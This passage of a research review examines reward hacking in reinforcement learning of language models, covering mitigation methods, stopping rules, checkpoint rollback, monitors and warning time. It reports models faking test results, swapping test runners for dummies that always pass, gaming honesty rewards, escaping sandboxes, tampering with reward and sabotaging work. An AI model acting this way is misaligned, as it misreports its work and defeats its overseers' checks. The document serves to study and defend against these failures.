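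SignCert-PO, which Ono and colleagues introduced in April 2026, gives less weight to doubtful responses one at a time. A reward error does most harm when it puts a response on the wrong side of its group's average, because training then pushes in the wrong direction. For response $j$, the method calculates how much the last layer of the reward model would have to change to move the response across the average:

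$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\|h_j - \bar h\|}.$$

Here $A_j$ is the response's score relative to the group average, $h_j$ is the reward model's internal description of the response, and $\bar h$ is the group's average description. The method then multiplies $A_j$ by $1 - \varepsilon/\Delta_j$.

Suppose two responses both score 0.5 above average, one at a distance of 1 from the average description and the other at a distance of 5. $\Delta$ is then 0.5 for the first and 0.1 for the second. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the first response's score falls to 0.3 and the second's to −0.5, so training makes the second response less likely. In practice, Ono and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ in each batch so that a chosen share of responses has $\Delta$ below it.

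The formula suggests that this method would miss exploits that earn a large reward and whose descriptions in the reward model are close to those of honest work. If a group contains only exploits and honest failures, $\Delta$ is the same for every response and equals the reward gap divided by the distance between the two descriptions, which is large for these exploits. They would therefore seem reliable, and the method does not limit how common they can become.

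SignCert-PO had a higher final win rate than four other methods in five of six comparisons. The exception was Qwen 2.5 1.5B on summarisation, where it scored 66.0% and BSPO, which changes the reward model's training, scored 78.3%. Ono and colleagues also tracked how often the proxy and true rewards disagreed about whether a response was above average. The disagreement rate grew during ordinary training and stayed substantially lower with SignCert-PO. This is evidence that deterioration was slower over training steps, but it doesn't give a time to exploit, because no threshold marks when hacking began.

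### Does early caution make later hacking worse?

All these methods act while the policy trains on the proxy reward. A developer can also make the policy cautious beforehand by keeping it close to familiar behaviour. *Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) reports that this makes the policy find exploits faster, although it is meant to slow the policy down.

They first trained Qwen3-14B with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. A coefficient $\beta$ controls how close the policy stays to its reference, so a higher value is more conservative. They made three versions and then trained each with reinforcement learning on school mathematics problems. The proxy reward was the average score of three 1.7-billion-parameter reward models, and the true reward was the share of correct answers.

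To measure hacking, they divided the proxy and true rewards by their respective values at the start of reinforcement learning, then subtracted the true result from the proxy result. They called this difference the Goodhart gap, and they called the sum of its positive values across all steps the cumulative damage.

| Conservatism | β | Cumulative damage | Disagreement between reward models | Onset |
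|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.310 | 31.1 | 1.80 | Latest |
| Middle | 1.000 | 43.0 | 2.03 | Middle |
| High | 2.379 | 145.8 | 2.09 | Earliest |

The most conservative version had nearly five times the damage of the least conservative one and began hacking first. Sahoo and colleagues propose that conservative training narrows the range of responses, that the reward models disagree more about this narrow range, and that reinforcement learning then exploits the disagreement. They recommend a moderate $\beta$ instead of the highest available.

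If this is right, a constraint at one stage of training could shorten the time to exploit at the next, but the evidence is too weak to establish it.

Sahoo and colleagues wrongly report $p < 0.05$ for a perfect rank correlation between conservatism and damage. They have only three results, which can occur in six orders, so chance alone produces a perfect increase one time in six, and no set of three points can give a p-value below 0.05 in this test. They report no repeated runs, although their protocol for future benchmarks requires at least three seeds. They also fitted a curve with three adjustable constants to the three points, which guarantees a perfect fit, so their recommended limit of $\beta = 1.082$ has little support.

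The evidence on timing is even weaker. The results table gives the order of the onsets but not the steps at which they occurred, so the difference could be two steps or 200. Onset is the first step at which the gap crosses a threshold, even if the gap falls back immediately. The threshold is the 75th percentile of all the positive gaps, so it depends on the data.

The proposed explanation also conflicts with the measurements. Sahoo and colleagues measured the range of responses by entropy, which is higher when a policy spreads its probability more widely. Entropy was between 0.81 and 0.82 for all three versions before reinforcement learning, and during it the most conservative version's entropy rose slightly instead of collapsing. Disagreement between the reward models was only 3% higher at the high level than at the middle one, yet the damage more than tripled.

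Their theory doesn't establish how $\beta$ affects entropy. The main text states that entropy never rises as $\beta$ increases, but the proof in the appendix concludes that it never falls. The proof also omits the reference policy's contribution to entropy. When that is included, lowering $\beta$ can either raise or lower entropy. For example, if the reference policy gives one answer 99% of the time and a better answer 1% of the time, lowering $\beta$ raises entropy at first because it spreads the probability more evenly. If the reference policy already spreads the probability evenly, lowering $\beta$ concentrates it and reduces entropy.

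The most serious problem is the damage measure. For the least conservative version, the gap fell to about minus three million, probably because the model got no answers right in its first evaluation. The calculation would then divide later accuracy by about 0.00000012, a constant used only to prevent division by zero, and turn an accuracy of 36% into three million. The damage measure ignores negative gaps, so it would record no damage for this run at nearly every step where the model answered anything correctly, even if the proxy reward was rising much faster than it should. If so, the run's total of 31.1 can't be compared with the 145.8 of the most conservative version.

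Sahoo and colleagues also misinterpret the negative gaps as evidence that the proxy overestimates performance. By their definition, a negative gap means that the true reward has grown more than the proxy, relative to where each started.

The same $\beta$ also sets the strength of the penalty during reinforcement learning, so the most conservative version both started from a different policy and trained under a stronger penalty. Even if the runs differed reliably, it would be unclear which of these caused the difference.

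*Pessimism's Paradox* therefore supports only the conclusion that we shouldn't assume a conservative starting policy will resist hacking in later training. It doesn't show that conservatism speeds up hacking, that lower entropy is the cause, or that a particular $\beta$ is best.

The effect could still be real for a simpler reason. Suppose the preference data imply a reward one unit lower for an exploit than for honest answers. At the DPO optimum, $\beta = 0.310$ reduces the exploit's odds by a factor of 25, but $\beta = 2.379$ reduces them by only a third, so the conservative version would begin reinforcement learning with the exploit about 16 times as common. If the preference data instead favoured the exploit, as they might with long answers, conservatism would make it rarer and probably delay its onset.

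### An experiment that would settle it

A decisive experiment would vary the two uses of $\beta$ separately. A developer could train policies at three levels of offline conservatism, then train each further with reinforcement learning under two KL penalties, one of them zero. Ten runs of each combination would require 60 reinforcement learning runs. Each should start from a checkpoint produced by its own DPO training run, because ten runs from one checkpoint can't show how much checkpoints differ.

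The environment should have a known loophole and a hidden test of correctness. The onset of hacking should be the step at which exploits first reach a fixed share of rollouts at two evaluations in a row, and the threshold should be the same for every run. The developer should report true accuracy instead of dividing it by its starting value, which may be zero. Runs without hacking should be counted as censored.

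If the step at which exploitation begins varies between seeds by about 20% of its average, ten runs per group would usually detect a difference of slightly more than 25% between the groups' averages. Based on the compute Deng and colleagues used per run, the reinforcement learning would take about 2,900 GPU-hours with a 4-billion-parameter model and more with a 14-billion-parameter model.

The developer should also measure how often each starting policy earns reward through the loophole. If conservative policies hack sooner only when they start with a higher rate of rewarded exploits, that rate explains the paradox. If they hack sooner from the same starting rate, with no online penalty, conservative training has made the policy easier to push towards the exploit. To test whether less varied responses are the cause, the developer could raise the conservative policies' sampling temperature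 until their entropy matches that of the other policies, then check whether they still hack sooner.

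## What a delay is worth

The value of a delay depends on how the developer uses it. It helps a developer who finishes training before reward hacking starts, who stops or goes back to an earlier checkpoint, or who finds the loophole and closes it in time.

### Finishing before onset

In the invented runs used to illustrate survival curves, the constraint delayed the median onset of reward hacking from step 100 to step 300. How much this helps depends on how long the developer trains.

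| Length of training | Runs that hack without the constraint | Runs that hack with it |
|---|---|---|
| 75 steps | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 140 steps | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 250 steps | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| 400 steps | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The constraint helps most at around 140 steps. It doesn't help at 75 steps, and by 400 steps most of the constrained runs have hacked too.

The main advantage of finishing training before hacking starts is that it doesn't require a detector, but the developer has to keep to the planned length. If the proxy reward is still rising at step 140, the developer may be tempted to continue, even though the rise may come from early hacking. The planned length also has to allow for the earliest onset of hacking, not just the median. In the constrained runs, the earliest onset was step 150.

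### Stopping early

A developer could instead stop as soon as further training starts to do harm, but the true reward isn't visible during training. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a stopping rule that needs only the proxy reward and a limit on how far it can differ from the true one.

A policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each situation. Each reward then corresponds to a direction in the space of possible policies, and the angle between two directions measures how differently the two rewards rank policies. If the angle is zero, the rankings are identical.

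Suppose training is moving the policy in a direction at an angle $\varphi$ to the proxy reward. The proxy then rises at a rate proportional to $\cos\varphi$. If the true reward is within an angle $\theta$ of the proxy, it could be as much as $\varphi + \theta$ away from the direction of movement, and once that sum passes 90° the movement could be lowering it. This happens when

$$\cos\varphi < \sin\theta.$$

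The developer should therefore stop when the proxy's gain per unit of movement falls below $\sin\theta$ times its highest possible value. If the two rewards differ by at most 10°, training can continue until the gain falls to 17% of the maximum, but if they may differ by 60°, it has to stop at 87%. The gain tends to fall during training because probabilities can't go below zero, so a policy that reaches this limit has to move along it instead of straight towards higher reward.

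Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small artificial environments, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 squares. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments without the rule, but never fell when the rule was used. However, stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The rule stops training as soon as any possible true reward within the permitted angle could fall, even though the actual true reward would often have kept rising.

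The rule would be hard to apply to a language model, because a developer could only estimate the policy's behaviour from samples and would also have to know the angle $\theta$. If the developer assumes too small an angle, the guarantee fails.

The guarantee can also hold while exploits become more common. For example, suppose a task has three possible responses: a correct answer, an exploit and a failure. The proxy reward for these is 1, 1 and 0, and the true reward is 1, 0 and 0, so the angle between them is 60°. If the policy starts by choosing each response a third of the time, training raises the probabilities of the correct answer and the exploit equally until failures disappear. The average true reward rises from one third to one half, so the guarantee holds, but exploits also rise from a third of responses to half.

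### Going back to a checkpoint

In practice, a developer is more likely to stop training when a monitor or a person detects hacking, and then restore an earlier version of the model. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes such a case in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In February 2026, it discarded three days of reinforcement learning on its model Mythos Preview. The model had begun to write notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that never mentioned one, and it was adding excessive caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic returned to a checkpoint from before the model had learned these habits, changed the environments and resumed training.

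It matters that Anthropic went back instead of correcting the reward and carrying on. Beigi and colleagues tried the alternative with a 14-billion-parameter coding model that had learned to exploit an incomplete set of tests. At about step 180, when 40% of its responses were hacks, they switched to the complete tests, and hacking fell to 3%. When they restored the incomplete tests 80 steps later, hacking returned to 25% of responses within 22 steps, compared with 164 steps the first time. Training on a correct reward suppressed the hacking but did not restore the original delay.

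If the developer returns to step 100 but leaves the loophole open, hacking will probably take hold again about 64 steps later, so the developer needs to find the loophole, or at least change the training enough to avoid it.

### The price in true performance

Delaying the onset of reward hacking is useful only if the model learns something in the extra time. Deng and colleagues used their simulator to choose four problem orderings. Compared with four ordinary orderings, these delayed onset by 96.6% but raised honest accuracy before onset by only 4.7% in relative terms. If the ordinary orderings reached 30% correct answers, for example, the chosen ones would reach 31.4%. A developer who stops at onset would then do nearly twice as much training to gain 1.4 percentage points.

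The experiment doesn't show why the gain was so small. The model may have learned most of what it could from these problems before the extra steps began, or the orderings that delayed hacking may also have slowed learning. With only four orderings on each side, chance could also explain part of a difference this small.

Accuracy at onset understates the value of the delay to a developer who uses the time for something else, such as looking for the loophole. The delay helps with this only under certain conditions, which designers of vaults and alarms worked out long ago.

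### Detection and response

Suppose a burglar needs three minutes to cut through a fence and two more to force a door, and the guards need four minutes to arrive. If the only alarm is on the door, the guards set off when the burglar has two minutes of work left, and they arrive too late. Moving the alarm to the fence gives them the full five minutes, which is enough. The fence delays the burglar by three minutes in both cases, but that delay helps the guards only if the alarm has already gone off.

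The security writer Winn Schwartau applied this reasoning to computer networks under the name time-based security. His rule is

$$P > D + R,$$

where $P$ is how long the protection holds, $D$ is how long it takes to detect an attack and $R$ is how long it takes to respond. One of his examples is a jewellery shop with a plate-glass window, which a hammer breaks at once. If the alarm sounds after one second and the police take two minutes, thieves have 121 seconds inside. In his network example, software detects an attack in ten seconds, but notifying someone takes two minutes, getting that person to a computer takes five and fixing the problem takes two. The attacker has nine minutes and ten seconds.

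Schwartau set $P$ to zero for networks because nobody knew how long their protection would last. Time to exploit is an attempt to measure that missing number for training. However, it starts counting at the first training step, when there may be nothing to detect. If a monitor could first notice a problem at step $W$ and onset comes at step $T$, the developer needs

$$T - W > D + R.$$

The next table applies this to two invented constraints. It assumes that detection takes 10 steps, that the response takes 30, and that training continues in the meantime.

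| | First detectable sign | Onset | Warning | Steps to spare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | Step 80 | Step 100 | 20 steps | −20 |
| Constraint A | Step 280 | Step 300 | 20 steps | −20 |
| Constraint B | Step 80 | Step 160 | 80 steps | 40 |

Constraint A delays the onset of hacking by 200 steps and constraint B by 60, but only B gives the developer more time to act. A also delays the first sign of hacking by 200 steps, as a constraint that slowed discovery would. B slows amplification, so more steps pass between the first sign and onset. A KL penalty acts mainly during amplification, so it may lengthen this interval too, though it can also make the model's written reasoning reflect its hacking less faithfully.

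Unlike a jeweller, developers can pause the run while they investigate and restore a checkpoint if they are too late. If the pause is automatic, the response can take weeks without any further training, so most of the problem is detection. Otherwise, training continues until someone stops it. At Deng and colleagues' figure of 0.25 GPU-hours per step, a run on eight GPUs completes a step in just under two minutes. Forty steps of warning would last 75 minutes, and a team that was away for eight hours would miss about 256 steps.

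Pauses cost money too. If a monitor raises one false alarm a day and each takes two hours to check, the run is idle about 8% of the time. A developer under pressure to finish may respond by raising the alarm threshold, which leaves less warning time.

Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks in the summer of 2026, after its models broke into real computer systems during security tests. During the pause, it built a classifier to detect attempts to probe or escape an environment. It designed the training version of the classifier to avoid rewarding the model for evading it.

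### How much warning there is

The best evidence on warning time comes from Beigi and colleagues, who looked for signs that a model was learning about the flaws in its tests before it exploited them. They call this ability PRIME, short for proxy reward internalization and mechanistic exploitation. At successive checkpoints, they showed the model a fixed set of programs that passed the incomplete tests but failed the complete ones. For each program, they asked the model whether it was correct, whether it would pass the incomplete tests, and how it could pass them without solving the task. The PRIME score is the share of programs for which two AI judges found clear evidence of all three kinds of knowledge.

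The score passed 0.35 near step 124, about 40 steps before hacks reached a sustained 25% of responses. It also helped predict later hacking beyond what the current hacking rate could. Among checkpoints where fewer than 5% of responses were hacks, the hacking rate 20 steps later was 5% for those with low scores and 37% for those with high scores.

Forty steps isn't long. If a developer tests the model every ten steps and waits for two high scores in a row, the alarm comes 10 to 20 steps after the score first passes the threshold, which leaves 20 to 30 steps to respond. When Beigi and colleagues blocked two of the three loopholes in a model that already hacked, its knowledge of the remaining one rose only 12 to 17 steps before it switched to it, so the same testing schedule could use up all of that warning.

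The measure depends on knowing the loopholes in advance, because someone has to supply programs that exploit them. A high score can also be a false alarm. When the model trained on the complete tests, it scored about 0.73 throughout, even though it had almost stopped hacking. The threshold of 0.35 was identified by looking back at these runs, so a developer couldn't assume that it would give 40 steps of warning elsewhere.

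Beigi and colleagues found signs of reasoning about exploits in the model's internal activations at about step 96, compared with step 103 in its answers. But they built the detectors for these signs from the model at step 200, after hacking had become established, and a developer on a first run wouldn't have that model yet.

EleutherAI used the trend in estimated exploit rates to predict which types of exploit would emerge. The estimates were far too low early in training, but their trend was more useful. Six of the 16 combinations of model and exploit type eventually passed 10% of responses, and all six had steeper trends than the other ten in checkpoints up to about step 14. At that stage, exploits made up roughly 0.5% of responses across all types, and they didn't pass 10% until after step 44, so the prediction came at least 30 steps early.

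This was an easy test, as EleutherAI point out. Eight of the ten negative cases came from models that had never trained on exploits, so the method mostly had to distinguish those models from one that had trained on them. The models also learned by imitating examples, not by reinforcement learning, and imitation gives a much smoother learning curve. For most exploits, counting them might have worked just as well, since the overall rate had already risen about fifteenfold by step 15. The trend would be most valuable for the four types of exploit that didn't appear in any sample until step 25.

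### When repairs fall behind

A warning is useful only if someone can act on it. According to Anthropic, by the spring of 2026 it was producing training environments faster than its systems could vet them. People had to judge each environment that the automated checks flagged, and reward hacks and faulty setups began to appear faster than the company could filter or fix them. In April it stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of them for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration, and returned those to use only after repairing them.

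With a backlog of this kind, the wait for a repair can outgrow any fixed delay. If automated checks flag 20 environments a week and staff can repair 15, the backlog grows by five a week, and the wait grows by one week every three weeks. A constraint that delayed each exploit by one week would cover the wait for the first three weeks, and a two-week delay would cover it for six. If staff could repair 25 a week, no backlog would form and a short delay might be enough. Anthropic's freeze instead stopped new environments from arriving.

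Detection can also fail at the review stage. Anthropic found that reviewers had dismissed some correct flags as false positives, which left flawed environments in training. In a later assessment of the summer's incidents, Anthropic said that its pre-release audits had not revealed how severe the misalignment was, and that reward hacking becomes harder to reduce as models advance.

Repairing one loophole may also delay exploitation only briefly if others remain. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the exploit that had taken hold first, they delayed exploitation by only 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other. In two further runs they blocked the exploit that the judge accepted most often, but the same exploit as before took hold first. A developer who repaired only the judge's most obvious flaw would therefore have left open the one that the model exploited first.

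The formula that Lyu and colleagues fitted can be used to judge when a repair is worthwhile. If the most exposed loophole yields four rewarded exploits per step at the start and the next yields three, closing the first moves the predicted onset from about step 67 to about step 91, or to about step 138 if the next yields only two. The experiment probably understates the benefit of a repair, because the researchers had taught the model 14 exploits in advance. An environment with one serious loophole and a few obscure ones should benefit much more.

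### What wears a delay away

A delay measured in one experiment can shrink when the developer changes how the model trains. For example, more rollouts per step can make both the first sampled exploit and onset happen earlier.

Training several models at once has a similar effect. If $S(t)$ is the chance that one run is still clean at step $t$, the chance that all $M$ independent runs are still clean is $S(t)^M$. With a constant hazard $\lambda$, this is $e^{-M\lambda t}$, so the average time to the first exploit among ten runs is a tenth of the average for a single run. If each run has a 90% chance of finishing clean, the chance that all ten finish clean is only 35%.

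The loss is smaller when onsets cluster. In the invented data, the ten unconstrained runs started hacking at step 106 on average and the first started at step 80, only a quarter sooner. Onsets in the constrained runs were more spread out, with the first at step 150 and a restricted mean of 304. The constraint therefore multiplied the average clean time by 2.9 but the time to the first onset by only 1.9. The first onset matters if the developer keeps whichever run has the highest proxy reward, since that may well be a run that has learned to hack.

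More capable models may also find loopholes sooner. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) varied the abilities of agents in four environments with flawed rewards. More capable agents often earned more proxy reward and less true reward. In some cases, the agent's behaviour changed abruptly and its true reward fell sharply once its capability passed a threshold. A delay measured just below such a threshold would be a poor guide to what happens above it.

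Factors other than capability also matter. In *Countdown-Code*, Llama 3.1 8B never learned to exploit the arithmetic puzzle's test file, while other models of about the same size learned to exploit it in most of their answers.

*Countdown-Code* gives the clearest evidence that a delay can disappear when developers reuse a model's output. The researchers collected about 16,000 solutions from o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, and kept those that passed the tests. About 1.2% of the remaining examples, fewer than 200, had passed by cheating, so filtering by test results could not remove them.

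Before any training on these examples, only two of eight models learned to hack during reinforcement learning. The researchers then fine-tuned models that had resisted, and several began to hack within 100 steps of further reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B's final hacking rate was 96%. The fine-tuning changed more than the models' exposure to cheating, so the researchers also compared datasets of a fixed size in which 5%, 10% or 20% of the examples were hacks. Three small models took longest to start hacking when the share was 5%.

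Llama 3.2 3B eventually hacked in about 80% of responses with all three shares, so the lowest share only delayed hacking. Qwen2.5-3B's hacking rate levelled off at about 19% with the lowest share and between 45% and 52% with the other two.

A model that cheats in 1.2% of its answers would count as clean under any onset threshold discussed so far. A developer could therefore stop a run well before onset and train the next model on its answers. That model would then start much closer to onset. To keep the benefit of the delay, the developer would have to check the answers with something better than the tests the first model had learned to pass by cheating.

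### How bad it is to be late

The value of a delay also depends on what happens if hacking takes hold. If the only result is a model that fakes test results, the developer restores a checkpoint and loses some training. A delay is worth more if hacking also changes how the model behaves elsewhere.

In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that learned to hack programming environments used in Anthropic's real training went on to misbehave in unrelated tests. Among other things, the models sabotaged work, cooperated with malicious users and pretended to share their developers' aims. To make the hacks easier to discover, the researchers had either described the hacks in the prompt or first trained the models on documents about them.

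Golechha and colleagues repeated the experiment with open-weight models and got less consistent results. Hacking was common, but wider misalignment varied between models and runs. Among models that had learned about the hacks only from documents, the highest rate of misaligned behaviour, averaged over six tests, was 12.8%. Much of this came from one test, in which the model framed a colleague 65% of the time. For two of the four models, training on the documents increased misalignment before reinforcement learning began, so the onset of hacking cannot explain all of the misalignment.

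Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, found even less. They trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b in a wide range of programming environments without telling them about any hacks. Both learned to cheat, in one case by replacing the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success. The cheating carried over to some new environments, but the trained models showed essentially no new misalignment on the six tests from the original study. The models weren't immune to misalignment, since both became misaligned when Yudelson and Ivanov fine-tuned them on insecure code.

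Several differences could explain the disagreement. The documents may have taught models to see reward hacking as a sign of bad character, and the models then adopted that character. Models may learn many different hacks as a set of tricks but develop a general attitude from learning one or two. Yudelson and Ivanov also acknowledge that their training may have been too short or poorly tuned.

A newer experiment by Anthropic partly supports the more worrying view. The company deliberately trained a large Claude model on 80 real environments that models had hacked or that reviewers had found to be hackable. In simulations, the trained model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other systems, tampered with its own reward and gave advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. Neither the same model before this training nor several public Claude models behaved as badly.

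These findings may be compatible. Anthropic's model did harm in pursuit of high scores, and Yudelson and Ivanov also saw more reward-seeking in tests where the model could work out how to score. They didn't find misbehaviour where there was no apparent reward. So the evidence that hacking can make a model pursue scores more aggressively is stronger than the evidence that it makes the model malicious in general.

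The value of a delay depends on whether the harm comes all at once or builds up with further training, which nobody has measured. In a 400-step run, a constraint that delays the start of hacking from step 100 to step 300 cuts the time spent hacking from 300 steps to 100. If harm builds up steadily, the constraint prevents two thirds of it. But if most of the harm comes within the first 50 steps of hacking, the constraint prevents little of it unless someone stops the run in time.

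### Prevention or delay

The argument for requiring prevention is that developers rarely keep to the training setup in which a delay was measured. They run longer jobs, train stronger models and reuse what earlier models wrote. A constraint that doubles the time to exploit won't prevent hacking once runs are three times as long. A delay also leaves the loophole in place, and if no monitor recognises the exploit, nobody will use the extra time to close it. The finished model will then still have learned to hack, though with less training on the exploit.

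A training run is finite, however, and the developer controls its length. A constraint only has to hold for 200 steps to keep a 200-step run free of hacking. Permanent prevention may be impossible to verify, since developers can't tell from any number of clean runs what would happen with more training. It may also do too much harm, since a KL penalty that strong suppresses rare legitimate skills. A weaker penalty, combined with a good monitor and frequent checkpoints, might produce a better model that hacks no more than one trained with the stronger penalty.

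The second argument is right when the developer has fixed the length of training and, in repeated runs, even early onsets of reward hacking come after training would end. It is also right when a monitor that doesn't depend on the flawed reward can pause the run, and staff can close loopholes faster than new ones appear. In either case, the developer has to check the model's answers independently before training another model on them.

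Prevention is necessary when these conditions fail, and also when a single exploit does harm that restoring a checkpoint can't undo, such as breaking into someone else's computer rather than faking a test result inside a sandbox. Anthropic's models broke into outside computers in tests where a faulty setup had left them with internet access. If a training environment had the same fault, the first sampled exploit could do this kind of harm. KL penalties barely delay that exploit and a quantilizer may even hasten it, so the developer would have to cut off the outside connection before the first rollout.
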